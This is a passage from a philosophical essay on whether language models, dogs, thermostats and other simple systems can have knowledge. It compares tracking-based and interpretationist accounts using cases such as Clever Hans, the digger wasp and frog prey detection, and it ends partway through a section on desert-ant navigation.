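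*Do LLMs Speak?* (Leighton 2026) questions whether we should treat requirements like Brandom's as part of what it is to take part in a language at all. It builds on Huw Price's distinction between representing by playing a role in inference and representing by varying with the environment. The expert's belief that a fragment is Toltec represents in both ways. Fido's state varies with the bone but plays only a small role in inference. A chatbot's sentences about Kew Gardens play a large role in inference, whether or not they vary with anything at Kew.

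## Whether a language model can know anything

A chatbot can tell a user where Kew Gardens is, explain what a botanical garden is and defend both answers. Some philosophers conclude that it knows where the garden is in the same sense that a Londoner does. Others think it has a special kind of knowledge, and still others think that the people who build and use the chatbot know things but the chatbot itself does not.

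### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, credit language models with instrumental knowledge, which they define as knowledge of true propositions that a system has because of its abilities. A language model's abilities include giving coherent and mostly accurate answers to a wide range of requests. A model has instrumental knowledge of a particular truth if it has these general abilities and can infer that truth when a prompt calls for it.

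Training on text could produce such abilities. The abbreviation "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read", often comes before a summary. A network will predict the next words better if it detects that the task is to summarise and adjusts its predictions to fit. Once trained, it can detect the task from a user's request in the same way. Yildirim and Paul think this takes more than grammar, since someone could follow every rule of English without recognising that a text calls for a summary.

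They contrast instrumental knowledge with "worldly" knowledge, the ordinary human kind. Someone has worldly knowledge that p only if p is about the real world and they grasp it by using a world model, an inner structure whose parts are related in the same way as the things they represent. For example, people know that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball because they can imagine how the two would move.

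When Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, this question, it answered correctly ten times out of ten. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. They suggest that the model may have been comparing how plausible the phrases were as text, which works better for common phrases than for rare ones. The result is old and concerns one question, but the method is good. It resembles a test of adherence, Nozick's condition that someone who knows p would still believe it in slightly different circumstances. A person who can picture the ball on the box would still answer correctly if someone called the ball a sphere.

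Predicting text might be enough to give a network knowledge of the world. A network is too small to store all its training text, so it has to compress it. One compact way to compress thousands of descriptions of falling objects would be to represent how objects fall. But text can be compressed in many ways, and Yildirim and Paul admit that it takes "a leap of faith" to suppose that language models do it this way, although experiments with small networks trained on board games encouraged them.

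They expect the answer to be a matter of degree. Detailed world models take a lot of computation, and a rough one is often enough. A rough idea of how water behaves is enough to predict whether a spill will run left or right, but predicting its exact path takes a much more detailed one. A language model would therefore have about as much worldly knowledge as is useful for its most frequent training tasks.

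It is less clear why instrumental knowledge should be called knowledge. Yildirim and Paul write that it must be about the world to some extent to count as knowledge in the ordinary sense, but they define it without mentioning belief or justification. Their definition is stricter than the weak sense in which every student who answers "Vienna" knows the capital of Austria, because one correct answer is not enough. But if knowing where Kew Gardens is just means being able to answer questions about its location, then saying that a chatbot knows this doesn't explain why it answers them correctly. The inner structure that picks out tasks might explain it, but we could describe that structure without using the word "knowledge".

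Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, hold that language models lack belief, justification and the ability to evaluate truth. If they are right, a model would not have knowledge on the traditional analysis, however well it performed. This is one reason to ask whether it might have another kind of knowledge.

Daniel Dennett's view of belief would make the search unnecessary. He held that something has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as rational and ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Philosophers call such views interpretationism. For instance, the easiest way to predict a chess computer's next move is to assume that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. Dennett denied that people's states have any deeper, intrinsic meaning that a computer's states lack.

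By this standard a chatbot is a good candidate for having beliefs, at least where its answers are stable. Someone who assumed that GPT-4 believed balls balance better on boxes than boxes do on balls would have predicted its answers correctly until the wording of the question changed. Yildirim and Paul instead think a model's performance rests on its inner grasp of the task, which the model has or lacks regardless of whether anyone finds it useful to describe it as knowing things.

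### From answering to knowing

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the boldest position, that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start with ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, and then rely on the assumption that mental states come in networks. Applied to Kew Gardens, an argument of this kind might run:

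1. Asked where Kew Gardens is, the chatbot answers that it is in London.
2. To answer a question, and not just produce words after it, one must understand it and believe something about the answer.
3. Nothing can understand and believe things without having many other beliefs, and goals as well.
4. So the chatbot has beliefs and goals, and it has knowledge where its beliefs meet the further conditions for knowledge.

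The argument does not depend on how the network works. Functionalists define a mental state by its role in causing other states and behaviour. Cappelen and Dever say they are not functionalists, so they do not have to find something inside the network that plays the role of a belief. Similarly, people could see that bats find their way in the dark long before anyone knew how.

Many people would object to the first step on the grounds that we are speaking loosely or pretending when we say that a chatbot answers questions. Cappelen and Dever reject both explanations, partly because people seldom take this claim back when pressed, whereas someone who says that a lecture hall was empty will usually admit that a few people were there. But some people who say that a chatbot answered their question would hesitate if asked whether it really knows the answer, so the way people talk is better evidence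 that chatbots answer questions than that they know things.

The second step therefore matters more, and it is open to doubt. Davidson's flight-timetable computer also answers questions, in an everyday sense, but hardly anyone infers that it has beliefs about flights. Cappelen and Dever need a richer sense of "answer" that applies to ChatGPT but not to the timetable computer. There are good reasons to think ChatGPT is different, such as its ability to explain and revise what it has written. But the argument then depends partly on those reasons, and not only on the simple observation that ChatGPT answers questions.

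Cappelen and Dever are more convincing when they criticise two common arguments against machine minds. The first goes from "a language model predicts text" to "a language model just predicts text". This does not follow, just as Michael Jordan's being a basketball player does not mean that he is just a basketball player. A sceptic could add that text prediction fully explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody has shown this, and that if "everything" leaves out understanding and answering questions, the sceptic has assumed that models do neither.

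The second argument is that a model has no mind because it makes mistakes. But children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and adults remember events that never happened, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. Aliens with perfect memories could use the same reasoning to deny that humans have minds, because we cannot recall what happened 742 days ago. These comparisons are a good reply to people who think an invented reference shows that a chatbot believes nothing, but they give less support to the claim that it knows anything. A child who makes things up has plenty of beliefs, but we would hesitate to say that the child knows something just because one of the stories turns out to be true.

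Cappelen and Dever then go through eight things that critics say ChatGPT lacks, including a body, the ability to feel pleasure, and justification. Sceptics argue that knowing requires justification, that a chatbot has none, and that it therefore knows nothing. One could reply that the chatbot plainly knows things, so if knowing requires justification, the chatbot has it. That will persuade only people who already think the chatbot plainly knows things. Cappelen and Dever reply more directly that language models have evidence that justifies their beliefs.

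For Kew Gardens, the obvious candidate for this evidence is what people have written about it. A tourist who read the location in a guidebook has the same kind of evidence. But the tourist read a sentence and accepted it, whereas training adjusted the strengths of connections in a network, and it isn't obvious that this amounts to accepting anything. The model also usually cannot retrieve the text it learned from, though most people cannot remember where they learned that Vienna is the capital of Austria, and they still know it. The reply is more convincing if a user pastes the garden's web page into the conversation, because the model's answer can then draw directly on the page. Reliabilists can avoid the question of evidence and ask how often the process that produces the model's answers gets things right.

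### The map and the abacus

Goddu and colleagues wrote their letter in reply to Yildirim and Paul. A map does not know the way home, they argue, and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. People need knowledge to make and use such tools, but the tools themselves have none. They think a language model is in the same position, for roughly these reasons:

1. A language model is a model, and models are tools that people make for their own purposes.
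2. It performs no tasks of its own, and its answers are true and relevant only by our standards.
3. The ability to predict what comes next, however good, does not amount to a grasp of what causes what.
4. Only agents know things, and language models are not agents.

Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, had already made a similar distinction between what agents do with instruments and what the instruments do. He denied that computers even do arithmetic, since in his view they only manipulate electrical impulses to which people have given numerical meanings. He also thought that symbols are not information for a machine unless they are relevant to it.

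The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a thing can be a tool and also know things. A customs officer uses a sniffer dog to find drugs, much as another might use a scanner, but this does not show that the dog knows nothing. Cappelen and Dever could object that Goddu and her colleagues have moved from "a language model is a tool" to "a language model is just a tool". The dog differs from the scanner, if at all, in having aims of its own and acting on them. The argument therefore depends on the other three reasons.

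Goddu and her colleagues support the third by asking us to imagine lights on a wall that turn green, yellow, red, then green, yellow, red again. Anyone can predict that green comes next. It takes something more to understand that a traffic light outside produces the pattern, and that the pattern would stop without it. They cite evidence from developmental psychology that people acquire the idea of a cause from their own and other people's goal-directed actions. They also object to the name "instrumental knowledge", because psychologists normally use "instrumental" for what people and animals learn about the results of their own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food.

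Goddu and her colleagues are right that watching a sequence may not reveal its cause. But the text that language models learn from also describes traffic lights, power cuts, and what happened when somebody covered a lamp. A model that predicts such text well should also predict that the pattern on the wall will vanish if someone covers the traffic light. They could answer that a model can predict a sentence about covering a lamp without understanding what covering does. Yet people learn about many causes only from what others tell them, and nobody has tested the moon's effect on the tides by moving the moon. The disagreement is therefore about whether a learner must have acted before it can understand such reports, and the traffic light example does not settle that.

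In "Talking About Large Language Models", the computer scientist Murray Shanahan makes a narrower case against crediting a bare model with knowledge. Given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a model will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan argues that we are really asking the model which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of a huge body of human writing, and not who first walked on the Moon.

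That is a fair description of the task, but it does not explain how the model performs it. A quiz show contestant asked which answer is printed on the host's card would normally work it out by thinking about the Moon, not the card. Shanahan's point also applies less well to a chatbot, since posttraining rewards good replies and not just likely ones. His argument is about the bare model, and he allows that talk of belief may be more appropriate when a model is part of a larger system that can check its output against the world.

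### An agent that runs experiments

Such larger systems are now common. Suppose an AI agent is repairing a program that keeps crashing. The agent changes one setting, and the program runs without crashing. It changes the setting back, and the program crashes again. It then makes the change again and reports that it has found the fault.

Unlike the person watching the lights on the wall, the agent has intervened and used the result to tell a cause from a coincidence. This weakens the third reason, at least for such systems, because they are not limited to predicting a sequence they cannot affect. Reinforcement learning, which developers often use in posttraining, weakens it further. A model produces an output, receives a score, and becomes more or less likely to produce similar outputs. This is much closer to the rat and the lever than to watching lights, although the developers choose the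 score.

Goddu and her colleagues' claim that language models "do not really do anything at all" is also hard to maintain, because something changed the setting. They could reply that the whole system changed it, and that the language model inside still only produces text. But then the question of who knows what caused the crash should also be about the whole system. The fact that Fido's brain cannot dig by itself is no reason to say that Fido cannot know where his bone is.

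The experiment does not address the second reason. The user wanted the program to work, and whether it does makes no obvious difference to the agent. However many experiments the agent runs, it is still carrying out the user's task. Goddu and her colleagues describe human learners, by contrast, as social, biological organisms who make the differences that they need and want to make.

Whether this matters depends on why a knower should need aims of its own. The tracking argument requires that the behaviour serve some aim, but the aim can come from anywhere. A farmer teaches a sheepdog to gather sheep, and the dog can still know where the sheep are. The dog also wants food and rest, whereas the software agent may want nothing. But given the aim that the user supplied, the agent's behaviour still suits the fact that the setting causes the crash. A defender of tracking can therefore accept that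 the agent has no interests and still say that it knows what caused the crash. Goddu and her colleagues would deny this, but in their letter they give little argument that only something with its own tasks can know.

### What a sign means to a dog or a machine

Dretske complains that a computer's symbols have no relevance for the computer. He tried to explain what such relevance would be in a 1985 lecture, "Machines and the Mental". Beckermann quotes the lecture at length in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* and then criticises it.

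Dretske describes a police dog that wags its tail when it smells marijuana in someone's luggage. A state of the dog's brain occurs when marijuana is nearby, so this state is a sign of marijuana, and it makes the tail wag. Dretske nevertheless denied that the dog believes there is marijuana in the bag. The state means that marijuana is present, but this meaning does not explain why the tail moves. When Dretske himself smells marijuana and wags his finger, he thought, the meaning of his inner state does help to explain the movement. He put machines in the same category as the dog. Surprisingly, he wrote six years later that Fido knows where he buried his bone.

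Dretske used a doorbell to show how a meaning can affect behaviour. People have learned, directly or indirectly, that when the bell rings there is usually someone at the door. This correlation gives the ringing its meaning, and learning it changes what people do when they hear the bell. Beckermann points out that the same is true of Hasso, a dog that has learned that a bell means a full bowl in the kitchen. If the example works for people, it also works for trained dogs.

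Beckermann does not think the bell's meaning explains why Hasso runs to the kitchen. If it did, Hasso would not have run if the bell had meant something else. But suppose his owner decides that from today he will ring the bell only when it is raining. The bell now means rain, and Hasso still runs to the kitchen. Beckermann concludes that people and dogs respond to the sign itself, and that how they respond depends on the meaning they attach to it, not on what it actually means.

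This has the same flaw as testing Fido's knowledge by moving his bone during the night, because the owner changes the bell's meaning after Hasso has learned it. If the bell had accompanied rain from the beginning, Hasso would not have learned to run to the kitchen. So Dretske can still say that the bell's meaning explains Hasso's behaviour through what Hasso learned. But this makes it harder for him to exclude language models. If English speakers had always used "London" as the name of Manchester, the training text would have been different, and the chatbot would have put Kew Gardens somewhere other than "London". The chatbot has been exposed to the connection between the word and the city only through what people wrote, but Dretske's description of the doorbell allows for indirect exposure.

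Beckermann's own account is more favourable to machines. He notes that Hasso has no fixed response to the bell. Hasso may turn round if he is already in the kitchen, jump out of a window and come back in through the garden door if the kitchen door is shut, or go on dozing if he isn't hungry. Beckermann argues that the best explanation is that the bell makes Hasso believe there is food in the kitchen. He takes a belief to be a state that influences behaviour and that perception normally produces when, and only when, the fact in question holds. He adds in a footnote that a believer must also be able to update its beliefs.

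This is close to the behavioural version of tracking, but it uses "normally" where that version refers to the nearest possible worlds. It implies that a machine could understand signs if perception put it into a certain state when something was the case and it could learn to enter the same state when it encountered a sign for that thing. Beckermann saw no obstacle in principle to building such a machine.

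A plain language model does not seem to qualify, because it has never perceived a garden and so has no perceptual state to connect with the word "garden". An agent that works with files comes closer. It can learn that a report is in a folder by opening the folder or by reading a message from the user, and either might put it into a state that leads it to look for the report there. If so, the user's message means something to the agent in Beckermann's sense, although the agent's sentences about Kew Gardens might still mean nothing to it.

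### Consciousness

Beckermann suggests that philosophers turned from consciousness to meaning because consciousness is so elusive that it is hard to argue that machines could or couldn't have it. The later dispute about chatbots mostly leaves consciousness aside too. Yildirim and Paul define both of their kinds of knowledge without mentioning it. Cappelen and Dever discuss eight things that ChatGPT supposedly lacks, including pleasure and wellbeing but not consciousness. Goddu and her colleagues require agency rather than consciousness, though someone who thinks that needing and wanting things involves feeling might doubt that anything could have agency without consciousness.

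Dretske's 1971 definition of knowledge requires consciousness, because the chain of reasons it calls for has to end in an experience. A chatbot with no experiences would therefore know nothing, even if its answers depended reliably on the facts. Dretske's 1981 definition and Nozick's four conditions do not require experience.

Brandom's imaginary version of blindsight counts against the stricter definition, because he is willing to say that these patients know what is in front of them although they have no visual experience of it. The case suggests that a knower need not experience the thing it knows about. It does not show that a being with no experience at all could know something, because the patients are conscious in other ways.

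## Whether the test counts too many things as knowing

A thermostat has no language and, as far as anyone can tell, no experiences, but its behaviour depends on the temperature of the room at least as reliably as Fido's digging depends on where his bone is. If knowledge requires only the behavioural version of tracking, the thermostat seems to know whether the room is cold. Most people think it doesn't know this, which suggests that the test is too weak.

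### The thermostat, condition by condition

Suppose that a thermostat set to 68°F closes a switch when its temperature falls to 66, which turns the furnace on, and opens the switch when its temperature rises to 70. The room is now at 64 and the furnace is running. Let p be the proposition that the room is too cold, meaning 66 or below. The four conditions, with "is in a state that guides behaviour suited to p" in place of "believes that p", come out like this:

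1. p is true, because the room is at 64.
2. The closed switch keeps the furnace running, which suits p if the owner wants a warm room.
3. If the room had stayed at 68 all day, the switch would be open.
4. If the room were at 62, or if an open window had cooled it instead of the weather, the switch would still be closed.

So the thermostat meets all the conditions, though one with its switch stuck closed fails the third, and one mounted above a lamp that people sometimes turn on fails the fourth.

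A defender who excuses Fido when his bone is moved during the night can't exclude the working thermostat by imagining that the room has just warmed up to 67. The furnace would still be running although the room was no longer too cold, because the switch stays closed until 70. But this is a late change too, so the defender has to excuse it as well.

Nozick's original conditions give a different result, because they require belief. If the thermostat has no beliefs, it fails the second and fourth conditions. It passes the third only because something that never believes p cannot believe it falsely. The thermostat therefore counts as knowing when we replace belief with behaviour. A defender who wants to deny that it knows has to explain why Fido's state is enough like a belief and the thermostat's is not.

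Flint's test would exclude the thermostat because it copes with a last-moment change about as well as with an earlier one. The same is true of the go-kart that drives until it bumps into a wall. But the test would also exclude a dog that keeps its nose on the scent all the way to the bone.

### Accepting the result

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy credits a simple thermostat with three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and with the goal that the room should be OK. On his account, it has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs. It also doesn't understand the concept "too cold", because those words belong to our description of it. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reproduces a passage in which the philosopher John Searle calls McCarthy's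 claim that thermostats have beliefs his all-time favourite among exaggerated claims about computers.

McCarthy's reason was that it is legitimate to say a machine believes something when this gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He admitted that nobody needs to do this to understand a thermostat. It is more useful when we don't know how a device works. Thermostats can measure temperature in many ways, but "it believes the room is too cold" describes them all. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house got too hot, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. In fact, a valve had stuck. He would even say that a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace, since saying so may help whoever repairs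 it.

*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* limits which systems can be said to have beliefs. A good description of a system's beliefs should make them fairly consistent, let them change in response to observations, and explain the system's behavior as an attempt to reach its goals. It should also include no more beliefs than it needs to do this, so a stone that never does anything has none. Cars are more complicated than thermostats, but McCarthy found it hard to ascribe beliefs to them.

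People who give this reply often also hold that knowledge comes in degrees. Dennett's interpretationism supports a similar view, and the philosopher Jonathan Bennett expects the concepts of belief and desire to apply strongly to people and apes, less strongly to monkeys, and less still to simpler animals. However, McCarthy's thermostat differs from a person mainly in how many beliefs it has, and it is not obvious that each one is less of a belief. If Dretske is right that Fido's knowledge is of the same kind as a cosmologist's, the same seems to be true of a thermostat's knowledge, if it has any.

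Accepting the result therefore makes the tracking argument less interesting. Someone who thinks dogs know nothing could agree that Fido knows where his bone is in whatever sense a thermostat knows that the room is cold, and feel they had conceded nothing.

### Requiring that the state learned its job

Dretske's 1988 book *Explaining Behavior* offers a way to exclude the thermostat. *Building Belief* (Stich 1990) explains that, on Dretske's view, one thing indicates another if the first would not have occurred without the second. A thermostat's metal strip bends with the temperature, so its shape indicates the temperature, and a designer gave it the job of doing so. Learning can give a state of an animal's brain a similar job. Suppose a rat gets food by pressing a bar, but only while a light is on. Some state of the rat's brain already indicates the light, but at first this state has no effect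 on the pressing. Training connects the state to the pressing because the state indicates the light. The state is then a belief, or at least the beginnings of one.

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, describes the difference using two kinds of cause. A fall in temperature triggers the thermostat to turn on the furnace. But the thermostat turns on the furnace rather than the washing machine because someone wired it that way. Dretske calls this the structuring cause. For the rat, the structuring cause is that the brain state indicated the light, so what the state indicates helps to explain what the rat does.

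Ludwig thinks the learning requirement puts too much weight on the past. If someone had come into existence five minutes ago, we would still say that she opened the window because she wanted fresh air and thought opening it would help, although no training had connected her inner states to her movements. Instincts raise the same problem for real animals. If a wasp can find and sting its first cricket without having learned how, the learning requirement implies that the state guiding the attack is not a belief, however closely it tracks the cricket.

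Ludwig also objects that a belief does not have one particular effect on behaviour. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may do nothing, insult you back, hit you or start plotting your downfall, depending on what else I believe and want. Training that connects one state to one movement explains why the rat presses the bar, but not why the same belief can lead to such different behaviour.

The requirement may also count too many things as knowing. Suppose an engineer builds a thermostat whose switch is weakly connected to a furnace, a washing machine and a doorbell. The thermostat strengthens whichever connection is followed by a rise in temperature. After a few days the switch controls only the furnace, and it does so because it indicates that the room is cold. This device has learned its job in roughly Dretske's sense, but it doesn't seem much closer to knowing anything than a thermostat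 from a shop.

### Requiring more than one way to reach a goal

Ludwig's example of the insult suggests a different requirement, that the state should be able to guide many kinds of behaviour. Yildirim and Paul similarly tie instrumental knowledge to general abilities and not to a single correct response. The most precise version comes from Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, who calls it the unity condition. A system really has beliefs and goals only if some class of its behaviour

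- falls under a single explanation of the form "it did what it thought would get it G"; and
- does not fall under any single mechanical explanation.

The thermostat fails the test. We can say that it does what it can to keep the room near 68 degrees, but we can also say that its switch closes at 66 and opens at 70. The second description covers everything the first does without mentioning a goal.

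An animal looking for food may run, dig, climb, swim or keep still, in response to various sights, smells and sounds. These episodes belong together because each time the animal had evidence that some movement would get it food, and a description of the stimuli and muscles alone would not group them. By contrast, if we found that a simple mechanism turned a chameleon's tongue towards any nearby fly, Bennett thinks we would say "so that's all it was" and stop explaining the flick by what the chameleon thinks.

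Davidson objected that an animal could then lose its beliefs because we had discovered a mechanism. Bennett answered that it matters whether there is a single mechanism, not whether we know about it. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies might still have beliefs about them. Bennett agreed, provided that the creature can use very different kinds of evidence that a fly is there. He saw no strong reason to credit a creature with beliefs if it makes only one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus.

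One drawback of the condition is that it has no sharp boundary, since a system may use two mechanisms or two thousand. Bennett accepts this. Another is that whether a state counts as a belief depends on what else the system can do. A chameleon could have the same fly-detecting state as a more versatile lizard, but only the other lizard would believe that there was a fly. I think a defender of tracking can accept this, because the argument requires a state of taking p to be so, and a state that can trigger only one movement looks more like a command than a view about how things are.

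### The digger wasp

The digger wasp is the standard example of an animal that seems flexible but isn't. She paralyses a cricket, leaves it at the entrance to her burrow, goes inside to inspect, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the usual story, the experimenter moved the cricket forty times and the wasp never pulled it straight in. Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish", from the wasp's Latin name *Sphex*, for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent.

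In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879. Fabre found the same stubbornness in the other wasps he tested from that colony, but in another colony of the same species, wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. In the United States, George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related wasp on several days. On two of those days she broke out of the routine after about four repetitions, and on another after seven. The story probably reached cognitive scientists through a popular science book that mentions the Peckhams' result right after Fabre's, but later versions of the story left it out.

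The latest study Keijzer found is Jane Brockmann's, from 1985. She tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey to as many as fifteen different places. Twelve repeated the routine all fifteen times, ten broke out of it, five gave up looking for their prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Wasps may also have good reason to repeat the routine, since prey that a wasp pulls in backwards can get stuck in the nest, and some wasps go inside partly to turn round.

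These results show that individual wasps differ in how rigidly they drag in their prey, and that the famous version describes only the most rigid ones. They don't show that the wasps are flexible about it, since 12 out of 31 is still a lot.

Wasps can be much more flexible in other tasks. Gerard Baerends and his wife studied a species that looks after several nests at once and visits each without prey before deciding how much to bring. When they changed the number of caterpillars in a nest, the wasp adjusted how many she brought, sometimes even on the following day. This is good evidence that her behavior depends on what was in the nest.

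Even the wasps that never stop repeating the routine keep finding the cricket and bringing it back to the entrance, so the repetition is weak evidence that a wasp does not know where her cricket is. It suggests that she can use the information in only one way, which would count against her under Bennett's condition but not under the bare tracking test. A wasp may meet Bennett's condition when stocking her nests but not when dragging in a cricket, so we should apply it to one kind of behaviour at a time.

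### Requiring that it can correct itself

A thermostat with a lamp under it will mistakenly leave the furnace off in a freezing room. But this is a mistake by the standards of its owner or designer, and nothing in the thermostat detects it. We could require that a knower be able to detect its mistakes by some standard of its own and respond to them.

When the valve in McCarthy's house stuck, the controller kept trying to shut off the hot water, and there was no reason to say it knew it had failed. McCarthy imagined a better system that would check whether its actions had succeeded, report failures and adapt to them. Unlike Davidson's standard, this one does not require the concept of belief, so Fido could meet it by leaving an empty hole and digging somewhere else.

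An ordinary thermostat leaves the furnace on while the room is still cold, but this corrects the room's temperature, not the thermostat's reading of it. A requirement that the system correct its own readings would still be easy to meet. A thermostat with three thermometers could ignore any one that disagreed with the other two. It would then correct some of its own errors without learning anything or having more than one way to warm the room.

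The requirement also seems too strict in some cases. A very young animal might see that its mother is nearby and go to her, but be unable to notice when its eyes have misled it. It would be odd to say that this inability keeps it from knowing where she is when its eyes are working well.

### Four systems compared

The four requirements give the most conflicting results for systems somewhat more complicated than a thermostat. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, about a millimetre long, tends to crawl towards the temperature at which it has been feeding. A robot vacuum cleaner can map a flat, use the map to plan routes and update it after running into a chair. A language-model agent that opens the wrong folder can try another.

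| System and fact | Tracks the fact | Learned its role | Flexible | Corrects itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat: the room is too cold | yes | no | no | no |
| Nematode: it is getting warmer | yes | partly | barely | no clear sign |
| Robot vacuum: where the sofa is | yes | no | somewhat | yes |
| Language-model agent: which folder holds the report | yes, if it looks | yes | yes | often |

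The nematode meets the learning requirement better than the vacuum does. Its experience of food affects whether it crawls towards warmth or away from it. The vacuum learns where the sofa is, but a programmer decided in advance how it would use the map, much as an electrician decides what a thermostat will turn on. The vacuum does better on the other two requirements, because it can take several routes to the same room and can detect errors in its map.

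The agent can meet Bennett's condition even though it reads and writes only text. A list of files, an error message and a note from the user may share no pattern of characters and have in common only that each is evidence of where the report is. If the agent uses all of them, no simple rule about the text will describe what it does. If it only looks for one particular word in a folder's name, it is closer to the chameleon.

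None of the added requirements excludes the agent without also excluding the nematode. Someone who wants to count the nematode as a knower but not the agent has to require something else, such as the needs and aims of its own that Goddu and her colleagues expect a knower to have. Flexibility seems the best of the three additions for a defender of tracking who wants to say that Fido knows things but the thermostat doesn't. It doesn't depend on how the animal came to be as it is or require the animal to check its own perceptions, though it leaves unclear whether the vacuum knows anything.

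## Which fact the behaviour depends on

Flexible behaviour can still depend on the wrong fact. Suppose Fido digs wherever the soil is loose. Burying a bone loosens the soil, so if the bone were by the shed, Fido would dig there, and he might jump a fence or squeeze under a gate to reach it. His digging varies with where the bone is, but also with where the soil is loose, where his owner's footprints lead and where the smell is strongest. He could be responding to any of these proxy cues instead of the bone. The same doubt applies to a language model that answers from surface patterns in its text, but the cue is often easier to separate from the fact with animals. We could bury a bone without leaving loose soil and loosen the soil somewhere else. If Fido goes to the loose soil, his digging depends on the bone only through the soil.

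That alone does not show that he never knows where his bone is. Everyone perceives a bone through light, smell or touch, and a driver can know from a gauge that there is fuel in the tank. Knowledge also depends on how easily the cue could fail to match the fact, and on whether the animal would notice if it did.

### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse in Berlin who answered questions by tapping his hoof. He seemed to read, add and know the calendar, and his owner, Mr von Osten, sincerely believed he did. Pfungst's *Clever Hans* describes tests from 1904 that compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans was in a position to know the total.

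When the task was to tap the number on a card, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner didn't. With sums, he was right 29 times out of 31 when the questioners knew the answer and 3 times out of 31 when they didn't. Pfungst also fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans gave the right answer in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, and in 2 of the 35 in which he certainly could not.

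Pfungst found that people bent forward slightly after asking a question, to watch the hoof, and jerked their heads up very slightly when Hans reached the right number. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14.

These trials show that Hans could not read or add. He did know, in whatever sense tracking gives him knowledge, when the questioner's head had moved. He responded in about 0.3 seconds to movements that people never noticed unless they knew about them.

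Hans is still a problem for the tracking view. At an ordinary performance, his tapping did depend on the number on the card. If the card had shown 4 instead of 8, von Osten would have seen a 4 and moved his head after the fourth tap, and Hans would have tapped four times. In the nearest situations, the questioner knows the answer and Hans gets it right, so he seems to have tracked the number after all.

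A defender can reply that no state of Hans's tracked the number on the card. Pfungst observed that Hans "never knows in advance which tap is to be the final one". On the third tap, as far as anyone could tell, he was in the same state whether the card showed 4 or 8. Hans and the questioner together tracked the number, but Hans by himself tracked only the questioner. By contrast, if von Osten told a person who couldn't see the card that it showed an 8, that person would be ready to tap eight times before starting.

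### Frogs and small moving things

An internal state triggers the snap of a frog's tongue, but it is hard to say what that state is about. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reports that a frog will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, including a dangled bit of meat, but will starve when surrounded by food that doesn't move.

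Lettvin and his co-authors recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve in frogs held still. One group of fibres responded to small dark objects with curved edges, especially when the objects moved jerkily. These fibres did not respond when the researchers waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye. They responded strongly when the researchers moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when the object was fixed to the photograph and the two moved together.

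The fibres respond to the angle an object takes up, not its actual size. An object one degree wide is about an eighth of an inch across at seven inches from the eye, but about an inch and a quarter across at 70 inches. A single fibre's response doesn't distinguish the two, although the frog may have other ways of judging distance. The direction of movement can matter too. Valdez and Nishikawa (1997) cite Jörg-Peter Ewert's finding that a strip moving lengthwise, like a worm, sets off feeding more often than the same strip moving crosswise, which the animals treat as a threat.

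The philosopher Bergman considers whether the frog's state might indicate a fly, food, or just a small, dark, moving object. The state doesn't seem to indicate air-gun pellets, although a stray one could trigger it. Teleological theories, surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, hold that a state's content depends partly on functions. If the state's function is to get the frog fed, the state may be about food, and snapping at a pellet would be a mistake.

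On the behavioural version of tracking, we can choose which proposition to test, as we could for Malcolm's dog barking up the wrong tree, but each proposition has to pass separately. "Something small is moving in front of the frog" passes easily. "There is food in front of the frog" fails the sensitivity condition if a pellet would have been there had the food not been. It also fails the adherence condition if the food could easily have been lying still the whole time. A fly that moves into view and then stops is less of a problem. The fibres keep responding to it, at least until a shadow falls across it, and the frog remembers it while it stays in sight and nothing distracts the frog.

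The experiments therefore show that the snap does not depend on recognising flies as such. But snapping is only the first part of eating, and whether a frog swallows something depends on more than whether it is small and moving. Sugiura and Hayashi (2025), in *Mimicry between adult rove beetles and assassin bug nymphs with unequal defenses*, gave toxic rove beetles to 24 pond frogs. Twenty-one attacked, but 8 of those let go within two seconds of touching the beetle with their tongues. Frogs that had just met another noxious insect of similar colouring were more likely to reject the beetles. *The dual rod system of amphibians supports colour discrimination* also describes feeding responses to prey as trainable.

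### Ants that walk to the wrong place

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* searches for food alone on the salt pans of Tunisia and then walks more or less straight home. It does this by path integration, which means keeping a running total of how far it has walked in each direction. If it walks distances d₁, d₂, ..., dₙ in directions u₁, u₂, ..., uₙ, the way home is

h = −(d₁u₁ + d₂u₂ + ... + dₙuₙ).

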